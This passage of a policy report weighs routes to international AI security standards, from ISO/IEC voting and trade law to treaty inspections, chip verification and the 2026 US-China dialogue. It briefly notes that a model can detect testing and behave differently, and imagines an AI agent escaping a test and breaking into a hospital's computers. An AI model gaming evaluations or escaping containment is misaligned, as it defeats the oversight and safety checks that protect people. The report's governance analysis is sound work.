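Some technical requirements are also safe to standardise now because they don't depend on unsettled science, such as keeping a training run off the live internet, limiting who can copy the weights and testing the shutdown controls before a run. Numerical danger thresholds do depend on it, but waiting for agreement would leave each company to choose its own. A standards body could instead set thresholds that expire, perhaps after a year. If it could not agree on a replacement in time, the old threshold should stay in force,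 so that a company couldn't get rid of it by delaying the vote.

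## How a standard is agreed and adopted across borders

ISO and IEC usually take about three years to produce a standard, which would be too slow for a danger threshold that expired every year. But they have the best-established procedure for getting many countries to agree on a text. Faster and stricter procedures exist, but they involve fewer countries or require governments to give up some control.

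### From a proposal to a national standard

An ISO/IEC standard on AI usually starts with a proposal from a national standards body to the two organisations' joint committee on AI. A company that wants a standard on protecting model weights has to persuade a body such as ANSI or BSI to propose it. The committee's participating members, countries that have promised to vote and contribute, then vote on the proposal. The committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. Two-thirds of those voting must approve the proposal, and in a committee of this size at least five must promise to send experts. The committee won't write a standard on training frontier models unless a member proposes one.

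The experts form a working group and write a draft, and the committee's members comment on it. The group revises it until there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important issues. If the committee's leaders aren't sure there is consensus, it is enough for two-thirds of the participating members who vote to support the draft.

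Every national member then has 12 weeks to vote on the draft, including countries outside the committee. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the draft passes only if:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour; and
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Suppose 30 countries vote, all of them participating members, with 21 for and 9 against. The draft passes the two-thirds test with 70% in favour, but it fails because 30% voted against, which is more than the quarter allowed. With 30 votes, a draft can pass with at most seven against. When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is always the stricter test, because it requires 75% support rather than two-thirds.

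The two-thirds test matters when other countries vote too. Suppose the 30 participating members split 19 to 11 and 20 countries outside the committee all vote in favour. Only 11 of the 50 votes (22%) are negative, but the draft fails because just 63% of the participating members support it. This prevents countries that did none of the work from outvoting those that did. Abstentions and negative votes without a technical reason don't count, so a government that opposes a draft for political reasons has to give a technical objection for its vote to count.

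If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, members vote again over eight weeks, and the same two tests apply. ISO and IEC then publish the standard. Each country decides whether to adopt it as a national standard, with or without changes, and adoption alone doesn't oblige any company to follow it.

### How trade rules encourage countries to use it

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 members, gives international standards some legal weight through its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. A member that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Rules that follow the standard are presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

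Peru used this agreement against the European Union in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if the label distinguished them, for example as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, and the EU changed its rules.

A standard has this effect only if it comes from a body open to every WTO member. In 2012 Mexico argued that the United States should have based its "dolphin-safe" tuna label on a definition from a regional agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that the definition was not an international standard, since countries could join the agreement only by invitation. A standard from SAFA, or from a small group of government institutes, would probably fail for the same reason, so it would have to go through an open body such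 as ISO.

The trade rules are also weaker for AI security than for goods such as sardines. The agreement covers goods, but people use many frontier models as online services, which come under looser rules. A country can also justify departing from a standard if it has a legitimate aim, such as national security. A separate exception lets a country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could check whether such an emergency existed, but the United States thinks each country should judge for itself. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Trade rules might therefore discourage a country from inventing its own quality management standard for AI, but they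 would do little to stop it from using its own test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

### Government institutes that test together

National AI institutes can agree on methods without a treaty or a vote, by testing the same model and comparing their findings. They formed an international network in November 2024. A year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments still used that name in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

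In the network's first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results. The second exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Both people and AI models judged the answers, and the reliability of the AI judges varied. In the third exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, mostly to learn how to run such tests.

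These results are useful for a testing standard, because a shared pass mark is premature if three competent institutes get different scores from the same model. The institutes learned this without having to agree on how much danger to accept. However, the exercises relied heavily on models with published weights, which anyone can test without permission. Joint tests of an unreleased model would need cooperation from the developer, and probably from the developer's government.

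*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that these institutes should help to write standards, and under the right conditions could write some themselves. They have technical staff, contacts abroad and the standing of a public body. They also don't live on sales of standards, as ISO and IEC partly do, so they could publish a text free of charge. The paper rates three possible groups of countries:

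| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly American allies | High | Low | High | Danger thresholds and test methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Terminology and making systems work together |

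The ratings are judgements, but they suggest a sensible order of work. Allied institutes could write a test method quickly and later submit it to the ISO/IEC committee, which would give it wider support and a better position under trade rules. One body represents each country on that committee, so an institute would advise its national standards body, which might also nominate one of the institute's experts to a technical working group. According to the paper, the institutes could help prevent industry capture there, because general standards bodies know little about AI and depend on companies to explain it.

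This case has weakened in one respect since 2024. It assumes that the institutes will get more money and a broader mandate, but the American institute has a small budget and uncertain independence. Britain's institute has more money, but it mainly does research and testing and would need a new mandate to write standards.

### Accepting another country's checks

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's tests or certificates. This requires a great deal of trust between regulators. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's checks on six groups of products. The arrangement worked for telecommunications equipment but failed for electrical safety, because the American workplace safety agency would not accept European certifiers on the agreed terms. The EU suspended that part in 2003. The two sides did not fully recognise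 each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines until 2019.

In computer security, more than 30 countries accept one another's certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. In 2014 they limited this to fairly basic checks, except where they have agreed on a detailed specification for that type of product. Governments still do their own checks on equipment that protects their most important secrets. They would probably treat frontier models similarly, accepting a foreign certificate for a company's access controls but not a foreign finding that a model can't help anyone build a weapon.

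### Chemical safety tests

The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a more successful scheme, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. Before this, a company that wanted to sell a pesticide in several countries might have to repeat the same animal tests for each one. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines describe the method, such as how many animals to use and at what doses. The principles cover how a laboratory plans a study and how it records and stores the data. Several countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have since joined.

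The rules on record-keeping were a response to fraud. In 1976 American officials began to uncover fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies. Regulators had relied on its studies to approve many products.

Each country in the scheme therefore has an authority that inspects its laboratories, typically about every two years. Inspectors also choose individual studies and compare the raw data with the final report. If a foreign regulator doubts a study, it can ask the laboratory's home authority to audit it. Inspectors from other countries visit each national authority about once every ten years to check whether its inspections are good enough. This allows a regulator in Canada to rely on a laboratory in Japan that its own inspectors have not visited.

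In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals, mainly this scheme, saved governments and companies more than €309 million a year after costs, about twice its 2010 estimate. The OECD has an interest in reporting a large saving, and the calculation depends on how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated, a number nobody can observe. But even a much smaller saving would easily justify the cost of the inspections.

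Countries in the scheme agree to accept each other's data but not each other's conclusions, so one government can ban a pesticide and another can approve it after reading the same study. This would suit AI, because governments that disagree about how much risk to accept could still share a test report. AI also has the same problem of duplicate testing, because a few developers face similar requests from several countries.

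The other conditions are mostly missing. There are no agreed guidelines for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and nobody inspects the organisations that run such tests. A chemical stays the same for decades, while a developer may change a model's safeguards within a week of the test. A model, unlike a chemical, can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Auditors would need the full record of what a model did, and in a test for biological weapons that record may be too dangerous to send abroad. A first agreement could leave out weapons tests and cover less sensitive ones, such as tests of how often an agent leaks a customer's personal data.

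### Medicines

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is the closest precedent for joint standard-writing between countries, because regulators and drug companies write its guidelines together. The medicines regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States started it in 1990 with an industry association from each. They wanted companies to stop repeating studies because each market had slightly different requirements.

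An ICH guideline goes through five steps:

1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry writes a technical document.
2. ICH's members, including the industry associations, confirm that the experts agree. The regulators alone then adopt the document as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator consults the public in its own country or region, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The regulators alone adopt the final guideline.
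5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

Companies therefore influence the text throughout but can't adopt it. Officials can use industry's knowledge and still keep the final decision, provided they know enough to object. The American and European regulators usually know enough, because they employ or can call on thousands of specialists.

One early guideline set how long a drug should be tested in animals other than rodents, usually dogs, before people take it for long periods. American regulators had generally wanted 12 months, while European regulators accepted six. In 1998, after reviewing what longer tests had found in past studies, the experts settled on nine months, although Europe continued to accept six. This shows that officials and companies can agree on a number, but it probably helped that they had decades of results to review, which nobody has for frontier models.

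The six founders ran ICH until 2015, and an international drug industry federation provided its secretariat. That year it became an independent association under Swiss law, with its own staff, membership fees and an assembly of all members. Regulators from other countries could become full members if they took part regularly and had put a few basic guidelines into effect. China's regulator joined in 2017, and ICH now has more than 20 members. The founders wrote the early rules without most of the countries that later followed them, which was quick but not very fair to those countries.

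The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in the early 2000s that harmonisation had often meant adopting the less demanding requirement, which benefited companies more than patients. No patient group is a member of the ICH, so patients must rely on regulators or the public consultation. An ICH for AI could add public-interest representatives to the working groups at little cost.

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that made ICH work. A few companies build most of the products, sell them in many countries, and would like one set of tests instead of several. But ICH's three founding regulators could already keep a drug off the market, which gave companies a strong reason to cooperate and made the guidelines matter as soon as regulators adopted them. Few governments have that power over AI models. They could agree an international guideline before they have it, but until then a company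 could help write the guideline and ignore it.

### When one market's rules spread

A large market's rules can become an international standard without other countries agreeing to them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. When the EU required phones to have a USB-C charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide because making two versions would have been inconvenient. The effect requires a market too valuable for companies to leave, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a product that is expensive to vary between countries.

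AI security meets the last condition unusually well. A developer that strengthens the protection of its model weights to comply with European law protects the same weights for everyone, and it is unlikely to train a second model under weaker controls for customers elsewhere. Rules about release are easier to confine to one market because a developer can withhold a model there, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Other countries also have no say in the large market's rules, which may not suit them.

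### A treaty body

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a gradual path to an international agency that could check whether countries follow common standards. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models his proposed International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The new agency would do the same three jobs for frontier AI.

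The process starts with national law. Developers would tell their government about large training runs, assess the risks beforehand, protect the weights and submit to independent tests before release. Governments would also audit the largest data centres. The agency would then grow in five phases:

1. National AI institutes evaluate a new generation of models.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and test together.
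3. Governments agree on common safeguards at international AI summits.
4. An agency starts to monitor compliance, first by checking that companies have published what they promised and later by remote technical means.
5. Its inspectors try out audits of data centres.

A second agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons, would give countries a strong reason to join. Its members would sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards. They would first give each chip an identity number and register it, then track every change of owner and check the records at random. Later they would build security features into the chips, and finally tie exports to compliance. A country that refused would soon fall behind, because advanced chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. Belfield also proposes a joint project,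 led by the United States and its allies, that would eventually take over the largest training runs.

Belfield answers three objections to the comparison with nuclear energy. Some critics say governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons. He replies that test results can supply the missing evidence. Others say software is too intangible to inspect. He points out that frontier training needs huge data centres, and that several steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies. Others call the IAEA a failure, but he thinks most assessments of it are favourable.

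The second answer depends mainly on the assumption that better models will keep needing much more computing power. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if cheaper training methods or training spread over many sites became good enough. Countries without chip industries may also see the chip agreement as a way for rich countries to keep a technology to themselves. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one that includes it, but such an agency could give its members no assurance about Chinese laboratories.

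Agreeing on international inspections of AI companies would be slow. The IAEA started in 1957 and agreed its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s. Belfield mentions an alternative by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify countries' regulation instead of inspecting companies. That would be less intrusive and probably easier to negotiate, but a certified country's regulator could still miss what one of its companies was doing.

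A treaty could also be much narrower and ban a few things outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, backed by more than 300 prominent people, seeks such an agreement, and MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) gives its deadline as the end of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar suggestion to the UN Security Council in September, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). He would start with something every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and add common tests and a system for reporting incidents. A ban is easier to agree on than an inspection, but it would still require a standard for deciding when an AI system had helped to design a weapon.

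### What governments have agreed so far

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. Reported numbers of signatories differ because the list stayed open. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the Dutch government's version a day later had 21 countries and the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

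The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent experts enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring countries together when AI reaches certain thresholds. The call isn't binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

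Its organisers deliberately left the form of the institution open. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, would personally like a UN body similar to the IAEA, but he didn't want to put off countries that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). President Trump still told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

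Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years, while companies carried on as before. He told reporters that the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws on AI and computer crime now, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the timing, but governments can enforce their laws while they negotiate. National enforcement also does little for countries where no frontier developer is based. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. The UN has since created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all UN members, but neither can impose a standard.

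Britain and Canada took a smaller but more practical step on 13 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible standards so that each can recognise suitable security practices, and will choose subjects for common international standards. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and have not yet agreed to accept each other's test results, but they are well placed to try because both have capable institutes and they have a long history of sharing secrets.

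Governments and companies both signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to have ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Under that wording, a government could recognise a standard written by companies, including one from SAFA.

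The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also adds "verification" to the matters on which the signatories want immediate results. Both versions list OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI. No American or Chinese official signed.

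*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French president's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister stressed that countries might monitor models in different ways. The promise to publish results in a standard format is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the next evaluation an institute or company publishes uses the same format as the others.

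Experts from China and elsewhere made similar recommendations that month. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends coordinated evaluations with comparable results and joint reporting of incidents. It assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Most of the others would have little to share under an international reporting agreement until they set up their own reporting systems.

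The next attempt will probably be at the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to advance international standards for AI. Unlike the Paris signatories, the G20 includes the United States, China and India. But it normally works by consensus, so any one of them could insist on a weaker text.

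## What stands in the way of global standards

A government or company that dislikes an international standard can delay the text for years or ignore the standard once it exists, without having to defeat it in a vote.

### How long two sides hold out

Economists use the term "war of attrition" for a contest in which each side suffers losses until one gives up and the other wins. Suppose the United States and Europe have each written a test of how well developers protect their model weights, and an international committee can adopt only one. Each side loses *c* for every month without agreement, and gains *D* more if the committee adopts its own test than if it adopts the other's.

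In the symmetric equilibrium, where both sides behave alike and neither can do better by changing its plan, each is equally willing to give up now or wait a little longer. Waiting a month costs *c*, and it brings *D* if the other side gives up. For the two to balance, each side must give up at a rate of *c*/*D* a month. Either side can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 2*c*/*D* a month, and the expected wait is:

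*D*/(2*c*)

If *D* is 12 and *c* is 1, the expected wait is 6 months, and there is a 14% chance that the sides are still arguing after a year. On average they lose 12 between them while they wait, which is as much as the winner gains. Doubling the stake to 24 doubles the expected wait to 12 months.

The formula assumes that the two sides have equal stakes and know it, and that the monthly cost never changes. It also assumes that they have no deadline and can't compromise, trade favours or ask anyone else to decide. Real negotiators can do most of these things, so the formula is better at showing what makes a delay longer than at predicting its length.

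The low monthly cost of delay may be the main problem for AI security standards. A phone maker loses sales while its industry argues about how phones should connect, but an AI developer can sell a model without agreeing with anyone on how to protect its weights. If waiting cost each side only 0.25 a month, the expected wait would be two years. Delay also hurts the people whom a stolen model might harm, but their losses put no pressure on the negotiators.

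The best evidence on delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied its work between 1993 and 2003, when businesses were discovering the internet. He measured the share of each committee's members who came from the private sector, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". The IETF also publishes documents that go through the same process without becoming standards. Companies have little reason to fight over these, so Simcoe used them to estimate how long a document takes without conflict.

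Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days of work on a standard. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which would account for roughly eight more months of work. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe thinks these authors may have been less able or willing to make concessions. Public-interest representatives on an AI committee could have the same difficulty.

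Simcoe's results support the idea that committees slow down when members have more to gain from winning, but they don't test the formula. In his own model, members bargain and can offer each other concessions, and some delay is useful because the technology improves while they talk.

Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own proposal. Holding out can help reveal which proposal is better, but it takes so long that choosing at random on the first day may be preferable. A neutral person with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better. An AI committee could give its chair this power after, say, six months without progress. The committee could also lower the stakes by specifying how many simulated attacks a developer's protection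 must withstand, which would let each side keep its own equipment.

### Three years of drafting

Even without a deadlock, ISO and IEC usually take three years to draft a standard, which is a long time in AI. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four months, which is close to some recent estimates. It would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If agents could complete a one-hour task when the committee first met, they could complete about three months of full-time work when the standard was published. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, but a danger threshold that seemed sensible when drafting began could easily be useless by publication.

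ISO and IEC have faster procedures. A committee can issue a "publicly available specification" if a simple majority of the participating members who vote approve it, and the specification lasts six years at most. Such a specification would suit a method that engineers expect to replace. ISO and IEC also have a fast track, which sends an existing standard almost straight to a vote of all national members.

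The fast track works badly when the existing text is long or controversial. In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted Microsoft's Office Open XML, a format for documents and spreadsheets. The text was over 6,000 pages long, national bodies sent about 3,500 comments, and the first vote failed. Delegates then had one five-day meeting to deal with all the comments before the standard passed in 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. A SAFA standard could take the same route, and would be more likely to pass if it were short and experts in other countries had already tried it.

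### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose a company or state gains 10 by breaking a rule and pays a penalty of 30 if caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected penalty is 30*p*. If it compares only these amounts, it will comply when 30*p* is greater than 10, so the chance of detection has to exceed one third. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to exceed 40.

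Maximum penalties vary widely. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million, which would not by itself deter a company that saved $10 million by violating the law once, even if the state was certain to catch it. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so a 2% chance of paying it would outweigh a gain of €10 million. Companies may also comply because they fear bad publicity or because their staff believe in the rule, but managers who are sure they won't be caught may ignore even a very large penalty.

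States are harder to penalise. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The chip agreement Belfield proposes would provide a way to penalise states over AI, but only those that couldn't get equally good chips elsewhere.

### What inspectors can see

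Chips and data centres are the easiest things for inspectors to monitor. According to Belfield, the supply chain for advanced chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment, where each kind of item on the main international list of nuclear-related exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In 2024 he estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites and the local electricity company would be able to detect a data centre of that size.

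Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send randomly selected chips a cryptographic challenge, a small puzzle that only the right chip can answer. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The challenge reveals nothing about the content of the work. If a secret run occupied 1% of the chips in a data centre, checking 41 chips would give slightly more than a one-in-three chance of finding at least one used in the run. In the example with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, that chance would be just enough to make the company comply.

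The calculation assumes that the auditor has a complete list of chips, but smuggled chips would not be on it. A fault could also make a chip respond slowly.

Outsiders can test a model once its developer sells access to it, and can examine it much more closely if the developer publishes the weights. But they can see very little of a company's algorithms or how it uses models internally. A better training method may fit into a few pages of code, which an employee can take abroad on a memory stick or remember. An inspector outside a busy data centre can't tell whether a model is answering customers' questions or helping to design its successor.

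Employees can see more of what AI developers do than outsiders can. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and an international standard could require similar protection everywhere. This would cost little and could considerably raise the chance of detecting violations, especially in developers' internal use of their AI systems. It would be less useful in countries where someone could go to prison for reporting a state laboratory.

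Many governments would struggle to check compliance even at home. In its November assessment of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions, or for overseeing data, supply chains and openly released models.

### Trade secrets and classified findings

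A thorough inspection could expose the information that a security standard is meant to protect. Competitors want to know how a developer trains its models, and foreign intelligence services want to know how it guards the weights. Belfield cites a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for model weights. No company then met the third level, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Admitting foreign inspectors to a company with weak security could do more harm than good.

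Worries about exposing secrets helped to stop an agreement on biological weapons inspections. By 2001 governments had spent more than six years negotiating inspections to support the 1972 treaty. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections could reveal drug companies' secrets and the country's biological defences without catching determined cheats.

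Chemical weapons inspectors use a compromise called managed access. Before they enter a sensitive building, its managers may cover equipment, put away confidential papers and log off the computers. The managers may also limit the analysis of samples to whether a banned chemical is present. An inspector of AI companies would need some computers left on, but she could accept a similar limit on what she learns. She could run an agreed test on the developer's own machines and take away only the score and a record that the right model took the test. Other experts would have to check the test software, because a developer could tamper with it.

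Classified findings are more difficult. China is unlikely to accept an American verdict that a model can help someone make a pathogen unless the US explains why, and that explanation would be dangerous to share. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese verdict. When testing whether models can help make weapons, governments could share only warnings and the general type of risk. That would help a country protect itself, but it wouldn't prove that another country was following a standard.

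### American leadership and China's standards

A standard that slows all developers equally can still affect rivals differently, because the leader may fear losing its lead and the others may fear being stuck behind. The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN in September, but has since said that he and Xi Jinping both want AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

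China's government says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), when a reporter asked whether talks between China and the United States were enough. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. Countries without frontier developers would have more influence in the UN than in a body led by the United States. China would probably gain too, because many of those countries are its trading partners.

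The United States and China also organise standards work differently. Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, explains that companies lead the work in the United States, with NIST as a facilitator, while in China ministries direct it and companies do most of the drafting. China's 2021 strategy encourages Chinese experts to join international committees, but also promotes standards through the Belt and Road investment programme and BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia and India.

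A Chinese standard on AI security may cover things that an American one could not. In 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published basic security requirements for generative AI services. They require a service to refuse at least 95% of a bank of test questions that it should not answer. The first category in their list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values". Other categories, such as discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, would be familiar in Europe or America. An international committee could agree on how to measure a refusal rate without agreeing on which questions a model should refuse.

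Some evidence suggests that technical cooperation can survive political rivalry. The American standards body ANSI runs the secretariat of the ISO/IEC committee on AI, which held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018 under a chairman who then worked for the Chinese company Huawei. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, warns against overreacting to China's role in standards. People who have worked with Chinese delegates told him that the delegates were often constructive, and that attempts to manipulate the process mostly failed because committees rejected weak proposals. But frontier models now matter much more to the US and Chinese governments than they did when he wrote.

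### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are almost identical, except that the Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue".

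Before travelling to China in November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the two sides first discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, since they can't coordinate if they disagree about what a serious risk is. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one.

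These questions were still open in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China would have to decide within hours whether to believe it was an accident.

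Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI start a major military operation by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement was not in any written statement from the meeting. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to define a major operation and decide whether an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation counts as involved.

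The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, with preparations under way through the trade talks. It is unclear whether it did. Using the trade talks gives both governments a regular reason to meet, but a quarrel over tariffs could then hold up work on AI incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation might start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A shared incident form would be a good candidate, since each side could fill it in without explaining how its models work.

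### Export controls and committee work

Export controls can interfere with standards even when no government intends it. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that can't receive American technology without special permission. American engineers weren't sure whether explaining a design to a Huawei employee on a standards committee counted as an export. Some companies told their staff to say less or stay away, which gave Huawei's engineers more room to argue for their own proposals. IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days, after protests from Chinese scientists.

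The Commerce Department took more than a year to settle companies' doubts about working with Huawei on standards. In June 2020 it allowed them to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence, and in 2022 it extended this to other organisations on its Entity List. A committee on protecting AI chips could face similar doubts, because its members would struggle to discuss a defence without describing the chip. The department could easily address this by publishing clear permission before the committee starts, with exceptions for the few designs it wants to keep secret.

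The United States tightened its controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures also cover chips that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip that China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own.

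This weakens Belfield's case for using chips to enforce an international standard. If the United States refuses to sell its best chips to China whatever China does, it can't offer them as a reward. If China learns to make equally good ones, the threat of a ban will lose its force too. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has time to make an offer. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* shows that the leaders' friendliness had done little to settle the dispute over chips.

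### Who can afford to take part

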